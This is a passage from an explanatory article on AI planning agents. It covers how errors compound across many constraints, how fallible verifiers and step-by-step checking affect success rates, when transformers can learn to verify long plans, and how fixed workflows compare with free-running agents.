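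The same multiplication appears when a plan must satisfy many requirements. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked free-running agents to plan trips of several days. A correct itinerary had to pass eight types of feasibility check, such as opening hours and total cost, and meet all of the traveller's personal requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 88.5% of the feasibility checks on average and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If these results were independent, 31% of its itineraries (0.885⁸ × 0.833) would be entirely correct, compared with the 35% that actually were.

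Soh and Lim also analyse an agent that proposes a complete plan, submits it to a fallible verifier, and tries again if the verifier rejects it. Let ρ be the probability that a proposed plan is valid, c the probability that the verifier accepts a valid plan, and f the probability that it accepts an invalid one. With at most q attempts, the agent ends up with an invalid plan with probability at most qf, and with no plan with probability at most (1 − cρ)^q.

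Suppose ρ = 0.37, as above, c = 0.9, f = 0.01 and the agent has ten attempts. It ends with a valid plan about 96% of the time, an invalid plan 2% of the time and no plan 2% of the time. An imperfect verifier therefore raises the success rate from 37% to 96%.

With 1,000 steps, the same verifier is nearly useless. Only 0.004% of the proposed plans are valid, and the verifier mistakenly accepts enough invalid ones that they make up about 99.6% of accepted plans. More attempts don't change this proportion.

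The agent can do much better if it verifies its work along the way. If we divide the task into ten stretches of 100 steps and allow ten attempts at each, each stretch succeeds with probability of about 0.96, and all ten succeed with probability of about 70% (calculated before rounding the 0.96). This requires a verifier that can judge a partial plan and an agent that can simulate attempts or undo failed ones.

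Feedback can also improve the proposals. Suppose each round of checks rules out no valid plans and half of the remaining invalid ones, weighted by how likely the agent is to propose them. For the task with 1,000 steps, 15 rounds would raise the share of valid proposals from 0.004% to 59%. Soh and Lim prove that if each round multiplies the chance of a valid proposal by a fixed factor, the number of rounds needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the task. If the agent keeps sampling from the same distribution, the number grows exponentially with the length.

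These results require the verifier's error rate to hold for every plan the agent might propose. A verifier that is wrong 1% of the time on average doesn't meet this condition if it always accepts a certain kind of bad plan, because the agent might tend to propose plans of that kind.

### When a language model can check a plan

Developers often use a language model as the verifier. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) ask when a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to verify long plans from short examples. They study planning languages in which each action has preconditions and makes certain facts true or false. An ordinary program can check such a plan exactly by simulating it step by step, so their results matter mainly for agents that check plans without such a program.

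How easily a transformer can learn to verify plans of any length depends on the rules of the planning language. Suppose a plan adds coloured balls to a bag and removes them, and "add red" is allowed only when the bag contains no red ball. The verifier can then check for a red ball by subtracting removals from additions, and transformers are good at this kind of counting. If "add red" is also allowed when the bag already contains a red ball, but has no effect, counting fails. After "add, add, remove", the count is one but the bag contains no red ball. The verifier must instead find the last action that added or removed a red ball, which is harder for a transformer to learn.

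Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to verify plans of any length in two kinds of planning language:

- Delete-free languages, in which actions can make facts true but never false.
- Well-formed languages, in which every listed effect of an action changes something whenever the action is allowed.

The proof uses an idealised model of training. The paper shows that transformers cannot learn some problems in this way in STRIPS, the standard planning language without these restrictions. The same is true when an action's effect depends on the current state.

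Small transformers were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. Their accuracy stayed high for the delete-free and well-formed problems but fell with length for the unrestricted version of the ball problem. Another test used Lights Out, a game in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. With one action per light, the transformer did no better than chance. With the game rewritten in a well-formed language, the transformer generalised perfectly to the longer plans.

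The rewritten game has a separate action for every combination of states that a light and its neighbours can have. On the five-by-five grid, this increases the number of actions from 25 to 512. It also moves work from the verifier to the planner, which now has to track the state of the lights to name each action correctly. But the restriction may have little downside in many standard problems. For 70% of the problem types in a 2023 planning competition, the official generators produce only well-formed problems.

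### Comparing a workflow with a free agent

Xavier and colleagues report no task success rates, and Zhang and colleagues tested only free-running agents, so neither paper measures how much performance agents lose when confined to a fixed workflow. The travel and shopping tasks in DeepPlanning would suit this measurement because the researchers built each task around a known solution. The best possible policy would therefore score 100%, and a workflow that scored 60% would be at most 40 percentage points below that.

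The best free agent in January 2026 solved 44.6% of the tasks on average, with up to 400 tool calls for each. Although it could follow any policy, it fell 55.4 points short of the best policy. A workflow could therefore do much worse than the best policy and still beat the free agent. Comparing the workflow with the free agent would show which one a designer should use, but it wouldn't measure the loss from the restriction.

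The errors that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that a workflow could both help and hurt. Even the best agents sometimes skipped a necessary tool call, such as looking up how to travel between two sights. A workflow can prevent this by putting the call on every route to the exit. The agents also failed to revise earlier choices when the complete plan broke a constraint. A workflow can force a budget check at the end, but without an edge from that check back to the hotel search, the agent can't fix a trip that is over budget.
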